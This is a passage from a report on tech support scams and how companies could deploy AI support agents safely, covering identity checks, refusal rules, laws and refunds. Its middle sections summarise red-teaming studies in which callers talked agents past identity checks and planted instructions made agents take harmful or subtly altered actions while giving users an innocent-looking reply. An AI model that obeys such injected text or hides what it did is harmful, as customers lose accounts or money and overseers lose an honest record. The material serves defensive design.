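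In Open Verifiable Calling, a project of the mobile operators' association GSMA, a "vetting agent" does the independent check. It confirms a company's legal identity and its right to its numbers, then issues signed credentials that phones could display without an extra app, according to GSMA's *Restoring Trust in Global Voice*, an article written by Numeracle, which sells this kind of vetting. The project's main milestone for 2026 was a live demonstration in Barcelona. *VESPER* (Wendt and Śliwa, 2026) proposes a narrower proof, that the company with a phone number also controls a particular website.

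None of these proposals has results with real customers yet. Even with better technology, vetting can't stop a criminal from registering a company called something like "PC Security Helpdesk", passing a genuine identity check, and making calls with a valid credential. The customer still has to notice that this isn't the company they deal with.

Whichever design is adopted, companies must be able to replace its signing method quickly, because quantum computers or new mathematics may break it. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithms. Hardman's draft already allows either of two signature methods, one designed to resist quantum computers.

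### Saying "I am an AI"

Disclosing that a support agent is an AI doesn't show which company runs it. A scammer's agent can introduce itself as "Microsoft's AI assistant", and if honest companies always disclose that their agents are AI, this introduction may even make the scam more convincing. The law may require disclosure, but customers also need proof of which company the agent works for.

Honest companies can lose sales by disclosing that an agent is a bot. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment with sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't disclose it was a bot sold as much as skilled salespeople did. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. In another 2019 study, by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people played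 a repeated game in which both players gain if they cooperate. Bots got more cooperation than real humans did when players thought the bots were human, but not when players knew they were bots.

Both experiments date from 2019, and the effect may be much smaller now that more than a billion people use AI. They also measured people's willingness to buy or cooperate, which is different from giving a stranger a password. The phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues suggests that quite a few people will give away confidential information even when they know the caller is a machine, so a dislike of machines probably won't protect them much from fraud. Neither 2019 experiment tested whether proof of the agent's employer would win back the lost trust, which is what a company with an honest AI agent most needs to know.

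### Customers without smartphones

Many of the people who lose the most to these scams have no banking app, and some have no mobile phone. The simplest way for them to confirm that an agent works for a company is still to call the company on a number they already had. This works just as well when an AI agent answers.

In Britain, anyone who gets a suspicious call from their "bank" can dial 159 and choose their bank from a list, and staff will confirm whether the call was genuine. Which? lists HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander among the banks that take part. Which?'s *Scam watch* recommends calling from a different line or waiting at least 15 minutes, in case the scammer is still connected. Technology companies could join a similar scheme, since an 85-year-old would find one memorable number easier to use than five apps.

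Nationwide also lets members discuss a payment with trained staff, by freephone or in a branch, before they make it. It estimates that this prevents £300,000 of scam losses a month. If staff approve a payment that turns out to be a scam, Nationwide promises to reimburse the member, subject to its terms.

Landlines could deliver some of the checks as spoken messages. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) proposes that, before ringing, the customer's phone send the displayed number a challenge that only its real holder could answer. A phone without a screen would play the result aloud. Spoken messages would also help people who can't see a screen, and *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) found that people act on spoken warnings. But a scammer could open a call with a recording that says "this caller is verified", and the customer couldn't tell whether it came from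 the phone or the caller. Spoken warnings are safer than spoken reassurances because a scammer would have no reason to fake a warning.

Some customers may prefer to involve someone they trust. Monzo lets its customers nominate a friend or relative who must approve large transfers. A support company could similarly send its confirmation to a daughter's phone if her father asked it to, so that she would see the payment without being on the phone with a stranger.

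An AI support agent that has to phone a landline should assume it can't prove its identity on that call. It can give the reason for calling in general terms, ask the customer to call back using the number on their card or bill, and hang up without asking for anything else. The company would have to staff that line well enough that customers who call back don't wait an hour, and an AI agent that can answer every call at once would help with this.

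## Which remote actions should an AI support agent refuse?

An AI support agent should refuse to ask for passwords or one-time codes, view or use an open bank page, move money, set up lasting unattended access, switch off security software, or ask a customer to keep a call secret. Large thefts by fake technicians nearly always involve at least one of these actions, which honest technical support rarely needs. Telling the agent not to do them isn't enough, because attackers in recent tests sometimes got AI agents to break their instructions. The remote access software and the agent's account permissions therefore need to block as many of these actions as possible.

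### Sorting actions by harm

Whether an AI support agent should refuse a remote action depends on how much harm the action would do if the agent is mistaken or the caller is an impostor, and on whether the customer could undo it the next day.

| Level | Examples | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | Explaining a setting, telling the customer which button to press | Nothing |
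| Reversible changes | Restarting the printer service, changing a display setting, blocking a website's notifications | The customer's consent, and a record of the old setting |
| Changes that are hard to undo or affect who controls an account | Deleting files, resetting the computer, changing a recovery email address | A second-channel check, which confirms the request by a separate route such as the company's app, or a human employee |
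| Refusals | Asking for passwords or codes, viewing or using bank pages, moving money, lasting unattended access, switching off security software, asking for secrecy | The agent never does these |

An action's risk level depends on its consequences, even if the action is easy to reverse. Antivirus software takes seconds to switch back on, but malware that arrived while it was off stays. The owner of a hijacked account can usually get it back, but by then a stranger may have read its messages.

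An AI support agent should also refuse to guide customers through actions it may not take itself, even though the customer does the clicking, because telling people what to click is how fake technicians work. An agent that may not press "transfer", for example, shouldn't tell the customer to press it either.

One approval should cover a whole task, such as "fix the printer", so that customers don't face a request for every click.

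### Six refusals

An honest agent never needs to hear a password, because the customer can type it into the company's own login page, which then shows the agent whether it worked. One-time codes are harder to rule out, since many genuine support lines ask callers to read them out. But that practice let criminals take $9,800 from Mitch's account, and approval in an app serves the same purpose more safely. Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam warning service, lists banking passwords and one-time codes among the things that remote access scammers ask for. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) describes an operation in which AI voice agents posing as Apple Support ask victims of device theft for passcodes, Apple ID logins and live codes. It is a rare documented case of AI speaking in a fake support call, although the scam starts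 with a stolen device rather than a fake virus.

An AI support agent should refuse to view a customer's bank page during a remote session. It doesn't need the page to fix a problem such as a broken printer, and the refund trick can't work unless the victim opens one. *How to Avoid Remote Access Scams*, a page from the remote access software maker AnyDesk, warns that a connected helper who asks someone to log in to their bank is most likely a scammer. Even a bank's own agent doesn't need to see the customer's screen, since it can look up the account in the bank's systems.

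An agent that refuses to move money also has to refuse to tell the customer to withdraw cash or buy gift cards, because victims often do these things themselves, as the Massachusetts man did when he withdrew his savings. A company that owes a refund can send it to the original card through its billing system, without touching the customer's computer. It should also bill for repairs after the session, since a scammer who charges $299 for a fake repair may break none of the other rules. Banks need a different rule because moving money is part of their job. Their agents should only make payments that the customer has requested and approved in the app, and should never suggest where the money goes.

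Unattended access, which lets a helper reconnect without asking, makes sense for a business with hundreds of computers. It saves a home user about a minute the next time something breaks, but a criminal could use it to get back in after the call. A daughter who looks after her father's laptop may reasonably want it, but she can set it up herself. TeamViewer, another maker of remote access software, recommends restricting unattended access to a list of approved accounts.

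Refusing to switch off security software is the hardest refusal to defend. Antivirus programs sometimes block harmless software, and briefly switching them off is a common way to check for this. Scammers also need this action less than the other five, because antivirus programs generally ignore genuine remote access software. The case for refusing is that an agent could be tricked into leaving the machine unprotected, and most customers wouldn't notice. The agent can suggest an exception for a single program and leave the decision to a human technician.

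A support agent loses nothing by refusing to ask for secrecy, because it has no honest reason to tell a customer not to talk to their family or bank.

### What a public list tells the customer

Publishing its refusals can also help a company's customers recognise impostors. A scammer can copy a logo, a voice or a case number for almost nothing, but one who kept all six rules couldn't read the code, see the balance or collect the savings, and would lose nearly all the profit. An honest company gives up very little by keeping them.

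Someone who breaks one of these rules is almost certainly a fraud, but a scammer may follow them all at first. Polly Fehler's caller spent the first call selling her a repair and asked about her bank account two months later. Customers therefore need to apply the rules to every request, even from a helper they already trust.

Scammers will also claim exceptions. A caller can say that the company normally never asks for codes, but that a hacker is in the account today. This is easy to believe if the real company makes exceptions too.

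| Share of honest calls that ask for a code | Honest requests | Scam requests | Chance that a request comes from a scammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

In this example, a rule that the company keeps 99% of the time is about as useful as a coin toss. Companies should publish only the rules they can keep without exception, even if that makes the list shorter. AnyDesk's page also tells readers that no bank or company will ask them over the phone to download software. That is too broad, because many honest support desks do ask this, and a customer who finds one false rule on the page may doubt the others. The *Anti-Fraud Guide* from bunq, an online bank, promises more narrowly that customers will never need another app to reach their account and that bunq will never ask them to use one.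 bunq can keep that promise because it concerns only its own conduct.

Customers also need to know which actions a genuine agent will refuse, but someone who has just called the number on a fake warning isn't reading the real company's website. The best place for the list is probably the screen in the remote access program where the customer grants access. Scammers and honest technicians often use the same programs, so a notice there would reach scam victims as well as real customers before they grant access.

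### The agent that gave away Instagram accounts

On 31 May 2026 Meta discovered that strangers were using its AI support agent to take over Instagram accounts. The agent helped people who couldn't log in and could send them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask for the link by email, but the system failed to check whether the address they gave belonged to the account. Anyone could therefore have a link sent to their own address and reset the password of somebody else's account.

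Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the abuse began around 17 April and that Meta notified at least 20,225 people, or about 460 for each day until the discovery. According to SecurityWeek, the hacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Meta calls its figure for Nebraska an upper bound because some people who reset a password may have been the real owners.

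Journalists described this as hackers tricking a chatbot. Meta said that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in separate code. Both descriptions could be accurate, and Meta's is more worrying for other companies. The hackers only had to ask, because the system sent the reset link without comparing two email addresses. A better-behaved model might have noticed some of these requests, but a one-line comparison in the code would have stopped all of them.

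The hackers could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password. Meta switched off the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users prove who they were before logging in again. It promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back.

### Checking the customer

A customer who starts from the company's app has already logged in, so the agent doesn't need to verify their identity again for ordinary requests. For everyone else, the safest rule is to send links and approval requests only to an address, phone number or device that was on the account before the conversation began. Knowing a birth date or sounding like the customer should count for little, since criminals can buy birth dates and clone voices.

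This rule is hardest on the people Meta built its tool for, who may have lost both their phone and their old email address. They need a slower route, in which a human employee could look at documents and the company could then wait several days and send a warning to every old contact before changing anything. Honest customers would have to wait a few days, but the real owner would have time to see a warning before a thief could take over the account.

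Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested how well AI voice agents check identity. They built simulated agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company, using seven models, and had another AI phone them under five personas, including an impatient customer and a helpless elder. Each call lasted at most ten turns. When agents could read customer records directly, callers got past the identity check in 9.2% to 18.0% of attempts, depending on the model. When agents could only send a query to the database and see the result, no caller got past it on any model.

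This is probably because an agent that can read the record knows the answer to the security question, so a caller can coax it out or persuade the agent to accept a near miss. A caller can't do either with a database that only returns "match" or "no match". The tests involved about 350 calls of this kind across the seven models, so a true failure rate of up to about 1% is still possible. Human attackers also did better against the identity checks than synthetic ones. The rule doesn't protect a customer whose security answer a criminal already knows.

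Support software should require a completed identity check before it carries out a sensitive action, rather than rely on the AI agent to decide when to check. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents in over 30 simulated applications while attackers tried to manipulate them, for example by impersonating someone. Every model checked identity on its own initiative less than 32% of the time, even when it had the tools to do so.

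The check must also use a channel that the impostor doesn't control. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two AI agents received a manipulative email and correctly refused to comply, but then relied on a Discord account to confirm who they were dealing with. A criminal who controlled that account would have given the same reassuring answer. A customer makes the same mistake by asking a suspicious caller for a number to call back on.

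### How often agents break their rules

Attackers can call a support agent and talk it into breaking a rule, or they can plant instructions where the agent will read them, which is called prompt injection. Prompt injection matters for remote support because the agent reads whatever is on the customer's screen, including emails and web pages written by strangers. Customers often ask for help because of a fake virus warning, so genuine agents will regularly read text written by criminals.

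Li and colleagues also tested the first kind, in which callers tried to gain powers they shouldn't have, such as getting round a daily transfer limit. Unlike identity checks, these rules still failed when the agent had only query access. This may be partly because the researchers told the bank's agent never to refuse help or send customers to other channels. A company trying to cut the cost of its call centre might well write similar instructions, which would leave its agent with no approved way to stop.

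Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built an automated attacker that used a company's own policies to manipulate its customer service agent. It worked better than common tricks such as emotional pressure, and simple defences didn't fully stop it. This gives companies some reason to keep the details of policies such as refunds private, because a caller can pretend to meet the conditions. The six refusals have no conditions, so knowing them helps a manipulator much less.

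*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of prompt injection, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models by planting text in material such as emails, code and web pages. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's reply to the user. Across all the models, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Eight of the 41 scenarios involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, which are the closest to remote support.

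Two tests from October 2026 used other attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared standard attacks with ones that aimed for a wrong result close to what the user asked for. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *INFUSE* (2026) ran attacks on 40 tasks and used a language model to judge whether each attack worked.

| Test | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Callers seek extra powers, agent has query access only | 3.2% to 14.8%, depending on the model |
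| Dziemian and colleagues | Planted instructions, success usually hidden from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt, depending on the model |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Standard planted instructions | 0% to 4.2% on one try, up to 6.3% within three |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Planted instructions aimed at a wrong result close to the task | 3.4% to 17.0% on one try, up to 43.4% within three |
| *INFUSE* | Planted instructions, average over all models | 19.6% |

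The rates aren't comparable because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. Li and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o that are now well out of date. Attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' study could see the conversation and know exactly which action to aim for, which real criminals usually can't do, but they had only one turn.

*On Task, Off Track* describes the pattern that matters most for support work. Newer models have become good at ignoring planted text that asks for something unrelated, but are much worse at noticing a small change to the task they are already doing. A support agent resetting a customer's password might never email the customer's files to a stranger, but still send the reset link to the wrong address. The models did better when the changed result was harmful as well as wrong, with attacks succeeding 1.4% to 5.7% of the time on one try.

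Even a very low success rate isn't reassuring if criminals can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 140 tries. A support line that takes thousands of calls a day might not notice 140 unusual ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

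Attacks on an AI agent succeed less often when its task is narrow. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on a simulated banking agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, 23.2% when the request was more specific and 13.9% when the user spelled everything out. These figures come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and few test cases, but the ordering held fairly well elsewhere. "Clear the print queue" is therefore a safer request than "sort out my computer".

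Filters that look for planted instructions can make a support agent fail more often than most companies would accept. In the same tests, one filter cut the success rate of a standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from below 10% to zero, but it also cut the model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### Limits in the software

Because the agent will sometimes make the wrong decision, the surrounding software has to limit the damage. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access that the current job requires. An agent that fixes printers can be allowed to change only printer settings. It can be limited to seeing one window instead of the whole desktop, and its company account can have no command for changing a customer's email address, so a caller can't persuade it to change one.

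The customer should be able to see what the agent is doing. TeamViewer says nobody can control a computer invisibly through its software, because a small box stays on the screen during the session. The box shows that someone is connected but reveals less about what they are doing, and the refund trick depends on hiding a transfer. Software for home users should also prevent a helper from blacking out the customer's screen.

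Sessions should end automatically when the job is finished, when nothing has happened for a while, or when a bank page opens. Ending the session should cancel the agent's permission, so that reconnecting requires a new approval. The customer also needs a stop button that cuts the connection without the agent's agreement. If the screen is frozen, turning the device off, as AnyDesk advises, still cuts the connection, although it doesn't remove unattended access.

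An agent's own account of a session may be false. In the contest, successful attacks generally left the user with an innocent-looking reply. The remote access software should therefore record each action itself and give the customer a copy, without keeping pictures of private pages.

Makers of remote access tools have added some protections of this kind:

- **Quick Assist.** Microsoft's *AI-powered deception* describes a warning about support scams, with a box that Windows users must tick before granting access. Microsoft also ends a session automatically if its risk signals suggest a scam, and it blocks an average of 4,415 suspicious connection attempts a day.
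- **TeamViewer.** Since 2023 anyone who wants to connect to someone else's computer has needed an account, according to The Star's *To fight fraud, TeamViewer now requires an account for remote access* (2023). The program also generates one-time passwords for connections and alerts users to unusual activity.
- **AnyDesk.** It shows a notice on its download page, blocks scammers whom victims report, and offers permission profiles that limit what a helper can do. AnyDesk (2023) also set up a task force with "scam baiters", people who deliberately waste scammers' time, and says it has cut off thousands of devices in scam call centres.

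Microsoft's blocks amount to about 5.5% of attempted connections, so Quick Assist must handle roughly 81,000 attempts a day. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many of the blocked attempts were scams or how many scams got through. Microsoft says it stopped $4 billion of attempted fraud in the year to April 2025, but that total covers all kinds of fraud against the company and its customers. None of the three companies says how many thefts its remote access protections have prevented, and scammers are still using these tools. NCSC's *Fake bank employees are asking customers to install remote maintenance software* (2026), a notice from Switzerland's cybersecurity centre, reports a rise in calls from fake bank staff who press people to install programs such as AnyDesk.

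An AnyDesk manager said in an interview on the company's blog that restricting features at the expense of the user experience was "not an option", because scammers are a tiny minority of users. That is a fair point about professionals, who would be annoyed by limits on a tool they use all day, but a weaker one about someone who just installed the program because a stranger told them to. Permission profiles won't protect that person, who has never heard of them. A sensible default would give new home users view-only screen sharing at first and require a delay before anyone could take control.

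### Harold's printer

Suppose Harold, who is 79, can't get his printer to work. He opens the app from the company that made his laptop, logs in and asks for help.

1. An AI support agent answers. The app lists the six things it will never do and shows a red stop button.
2. The agent asks to see the printer settings, and Harold clicks to allow it. The software shares that window and nothing else.
3. The agent finds a stuck document. It explains that clearing the queue will cancel the print job but won't delete the file. Harold agrees, the agent clears the queue, and a test page prints.
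4. Harold says that he really wanted to print something from his browser, and shares his whole screen. The page is his bank account. The software recognises the bank's address, hides the page and ends the agent's control.
5. The agent explains that it can't see or use bank pages, and asks whether anyone told him to open this one. Harold says that a man from "the refund department" rang this morning, connected to his laptop, and asked him to print the page as proof of a refund. The man will ring back at three.
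6. The agent tells Harold that this is a common fraud and that he shouldn't send any money. It asks him to phone his bank from his landline, using the number on his card, and transfers the case to a human employee along with the log.
7. The employee waits in the app while Harold calls the bank. Once the bank has secured his account, the employee helps him to remove the program that the man installed.

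The agent stopped in step 4 before it had any reason to suspect fraud. If Harold had only wanted a bank statement for his records, the agent could have told him which menu has the print command, and he would have lost perhaps a minute. The software might fail to recognise a small credit union's website, so the model should also have instructions to stop when it sees an account balance.

Step 6 is the weakest point because Harold may trust the man more than the agent. A human employee or the bank might persuade him, but there is no good evidence on which works best. The employee should have the same limits on codes and bank pages as the agent, because a human bank employee accepted Mitch's code from a criminal.

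### Customers the refusals leave stuck

Some people have problems that only a forbidden action would solve. Someone with a severe tremor may not be able to type a password, and someone who is blind may want help with a bank website that doesn't work with a screen reader. Requiring them to do these things themselves protects them by denying them the help they asked for.

*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, found that several participants relied on the telephone as their main accessible way to deal with the US Social Security Administration. One participant couldn't tell AI-cloned voices from real ones. Visual checks such as face scans are often inaccessible to these customers, so they may be left with voice checks, the kind criminals can fool most easily.

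Better design could remove some of the burden. A fingerprint can replace a typed password, and an app can read an approval request aloud through the phone's screen reader. If a bank's website is inaccessible, the bank's staff can complete the task in their own systems, so a third company's agent doesn't need to see the page. A customer can also choose a relative or a support worker to help with banking, and different rules can apply to that person because the customer knows them.

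That still leaves some people worse off, particularly those with no smartphone and nobody they trust. After refusing, the agent should quickly refer them to a human employee who has time and a safe procedure, such as an appointment at a branch. The unconditional rules are still worth keeping, because a scammer can also claim to be helping a disabled customer, and each exception makes the rules less useful to everybody.

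Companies should take the objection seriously because a customer whose problem isn't solved will look for help elsewhere, and the next support number they find online may belong to a scammer. A company should therefore measure how often its agent refuses a request and how many of those calls still end with the problem solved.

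## What does the law require, and who bears the loss?

US law already forbids almost every step of a tech support scam, but it doesn't require genuine companies to prove their identity to customers. Customers who are tricked into sending the money themselves usually bear the loss. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund many such victims, but the rule doesn't cover cash, transfers abroad or many cryptocurrency purchases, and much of the money in the American cases was sent in those ways.

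### What the FTC's rules add

Taking money by lying over the phone is wire fraud, so prosecutors don't need a special law against fake technicians. The FTC, which brings civil cases, needs its own rules mainly to get refunds. It used to seek them in federal court under a general section of the FTC Act, but the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that this section doesn't allow refunds. The FTC can still seek them when someone breaks one of its specific rules, so refunds can depend on which calls those rules cover.

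The Telemarketing Sales Rule bans false statements in sales calls, but it exempted most calls that consumers made in response to an advert. A scammer could argue that a pop-up was an advert, so the victim's call was exempt. The FTC ended this exemption for tech support calls with a final rule in the Federal Register (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025. The change covers any service marketed to repair, maintain or improve the performance or security of a device that runs code, unless the repairer takes physical possession of the device.

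The rule still exempts customers' calls when no advert or other solicitation prompted them, such as a call to a laptop maker about a fault. The exemption ends if the company uses the call to sell something else, so the company would come under the rule if its AI support agent fixed a printer and then offered a paid protection plan.

The FTC also had to estimate how much extra work the change would cause. It assumed that honest firms already make the required disclosures, so it counted only fraudulent calls, about 8.2 million a year at eight seconds each. Criminals won't make the disclosures, so in practice the rule helps the FTC against firms with a registered address and money a court can reach.

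The Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a business or government body, or falsely claiming a connection with one. Violators may have to pay refunds and, according to the FTC, civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) reports that by mid-2026 it had brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers. That is about 2% of the $3.5 billion people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. The six cases the FTC names concern tax, debt, health insurance and money-making schemes, not tech support.

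Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the tech support amendment in 2024. According to Legal Dive (2024), he objected to the commission making policy after that November's election. Rijo reports that under Ferguson, the FTC has asked Congress to restore its power to win refunds in federal court.

### AI voices and robocall law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. Callers need the person's prior consent unless an exemption applies, and the FCC required written consent for sales calls. The restrictions apply even when a person on the line controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

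*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, points out that AI-voice calls remain legal within limits, although news reports often described the FCC's ruling as a ban. For example, a bank's AI agent can phone a customer who has agreed to it. The ruling also covers only calls that the machine's operator places. In the most typical support scam, the victim dials a number on a pop-up, so the ruling gives little help when a synthetic voice answers.

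In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) discusses the AI ruling in light of that decision. A judge could now decide that a conversational agent's voice isn't "artificial", but that would be an odd reading of the word. The FCC's consent rules look more open to challenge. On 26 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that spoken consent is enough even for sales calls, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026).

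The FCC is also considering a request from the advocacy group Club for Growth to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without consent, including calls with AI voices. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) opposes the exemption in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* because it would bring more unwanted calls and could spread imitations of well-known voices. The exemption wouldn't legalize support scams, but it would make unexpected synthetic voices more common, so people would have less reason to be suspicious of them.

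### Must an AI say that it is an AI?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This has applied since 2 August 2026. The delays EU lawmakers agreed this year mostly concern other parts of the Act, though they also give providers of existing systems a few more months to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio. Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

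The United States has no general federal duty of this kind, and state laws vary:

| Place | When a company must disclose the AI | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California | When a bot would otherwise mislead people online to sell them something or win their vote | July 2019 |
| California | When a recorded message in an automated call uses an artificial voice | January 2025 |
| Utah | When a customer clearly asks, and in some high-risk dealings with licensed professions | May 2024, narrowed in 2025 |
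| Maine | When a reasonable consumer might take a chatbot, written or spoken, for a person | September 2025 |

Maine's law fits support calls best. Utah's relies on the customer thinking to ask, which a worried person with a frozen screen may not do. Criminals won't comply with any of these laws, so the laws affect only honest companies.

No general law in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to require a company to prove its identity to a customer. US rules require automated callers to state which business is responsible for the call and telemarketers to promptly name the seller, but a scammer can also give a business's name. European payment law comes closest by requiring dynamic linking for online payments, which makes each approval valid only for the amount and payee that the bank has shown the customer. But this doesn't prove who is on the phone.

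### A case that ended in refunds

Restoro and Reimage, two Cyprus-based companies, sold computer repair software and services. The FTC alleged that their adverts and pop-ups imitated Windows warnings and urged people to run a free scan, which reported faults whether or not the computer had any. The software to fix them cost roughly $27 to $58. Buyers had to phone to activate it, and the person who answered asked for remote access, pointed to more supposed problems and sold repairs costing hundreds of dollars.

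In March 2024 the companies agreed to pay $26 million to settle the case. A year later the FTC announced it was sending customers more than $25.5 million in about 736,000 payments, an average of around $35 each. That might repay someone who bought only the software, but not someone who also paid for a technician.

The FTC could recover the money because these were registered companies that took ordinary payments. It then brought a case, described in its March 2026 testimony, against Paddle, a processor that had collected those payments for the alleged tech support scammers in Cyprus. Paddle settled for $5 million, and ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the settlement set money aside for refunds. The Telemarketing Sales Rule allows cases like this because it forbids giving substantial help to a seller while knowing, or deliberately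 avoiding knowing, that the seller is breaking the rule.

A call centre abroad that collects cash or cryptocurrency is much harder to deal with. In July 2025 Indian police raided one in Noida that had posed as Microsoft support, and arrested its suspected leader. The raid followed about 18 months of work with Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and Microsoft. More than 100 people in Britain had lost at least £390,000 in total. The raid stopped that office's calls, but an arrest doesn't return money that has already left the country.

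### How much comes back

ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) carries an Associated Press account of a congressional investigation published on 27 October 2026. The Joint Economic Committee's senior Democrats, Senator Maggie Hassan and Representative Don Beyer, released the findings. They found that the government has no unified count of what it has seized from overseas scam compounds or returned to victims. The agencies gave separate figures:

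| Agency | Returned to victims | Period | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $336 million | 2025 | Scam victims |
| Secret Service | Over $770 million | Fiscal years 2024 and 2025 together | Covers many kinds of fraud |
| FTC | $1.83 billion | Fiscal year 2025 | Share lost to scam compounds unknown |

Americans reported nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses to the FBI in 2025, so the $336 million is about 2% of that. The FTC's figure of $1.83 billion looks far better but is hard to interpret, because ConsumerAffairs says that FTC enforcement returned just over $311 million in the same fiscal year. The difference of about $1.5 billion may come from Amazon's September 2025 settlement over Prime subscriptions, which included a refund fund of roughly that size. If so, most of the $1.83 billion has nothing to do with impostors.

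The three agencies returned about $1 billion in a year, or 6% of reported cyberfraud losses, if we use the smaller FTC figure and half of the Secret Service's. With the larger FTC figure, the share is 14%. Both percentages are too high, because some of the money went to victims of other kinds of fraud and many losses go unreported.

Seizures also get more publicity than refunds. The Office of Rep. Meuser credits the Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force, which targets compounds in Southeast Asia, with recovering more than $800 million for victims. Before recovered money can be returned, investigators have to work out whose it was.

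### When the customer sends the money

For most electronic payments from a US bank account, legal liability depends on who made the transfer. If a scammer gets into the account and moves the money, the transfer is unauthorised, and the bank must usually refund the customer, less an amount that depends on how quickly the customer reported it. This protection can apply even if the scammer tricked the customer into revealing a password. If the customer makes the transfer, the payment is authorised and the bank generally owes nothing, even if a scammer deceived the customer into making it. Wire transfers have separate, usually less generous rules.

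So either the bank or the customer can bear the loss from the same scam, depending on who sends the payment. Polly Fehler wired the $20,000 herself, and in the refund trick the victim also sends the money, believing it is a repayment.

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund customers tricked into sending money to an account they don't control, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100 and normally has to pay within five business days. It can refuse if the customer was part of the fraud or if it can prove the customer was grossly negligent. If a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves, the bank can't refuse for negligence or make the £100 deduction.

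In the rule's first nine months, firms returned about £112 million, or 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered. Under the earlier, largely voluntary arrangements, victims of this kind of fraud got back roughly 60%, though that figure included some payments the new rule doesn't cover. Refunds have clearly become more reliable, but it is less clear that fraud has fallen. According to the banks' trade body, cases fell 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but losses rose 12%.

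The rule would have done little for the American victims described above. It covers transfers between British accounts, so it would not cover Fehler's wire to Vietnam or the $420,000 in cash that the Massachusetts man handed to a driver. It also excludes victims who buy cryptocurrency through an account in their own name and then send it to a scammer. An American version would still help people who send ordinary bank transfers, but it might lead scammers to rely more on couriers.

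Other countries have chosen different rules:

| Place | Who bears the loss when a customer is tricked into paying |
|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving firms, half each, within the limits above |
| EU | The customer's bank, if the caller posed as that bank (agreed in November 2025, not yet applied) |
| Singapore | Usually the customer; banks and phone companies can owe refunds after some phishing thefts if they neglected set duties |
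| Australia | Usually the customer, but a 2025 law allows penalties and compensation claims against banks, phone companies and platforms that fail in their duties |
| United States | Usually the customer |

The EU's version would not cover a payment to a fake Microsoft technician, but it could cover a payment made when the second impostor in a "phantom hacker" scam calls pretending to be from the victim's bank.

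### Should companies share the loss?

The case for making banks pay is that they can spot and stop suspicious payments. The sending bank can see that an 80-year-old has never sent $20,000 abroad before, and it can delay the payment. The receiving bank can see that a new account has taken five large transfers from strangers in a week, which the victim has no way of knowing. If customers bear the loss, a bank saves money by ignoring these signs. Britain makes the receiving bank cover half of the reimbursement, which gives it a reason to close money mules' accounts.

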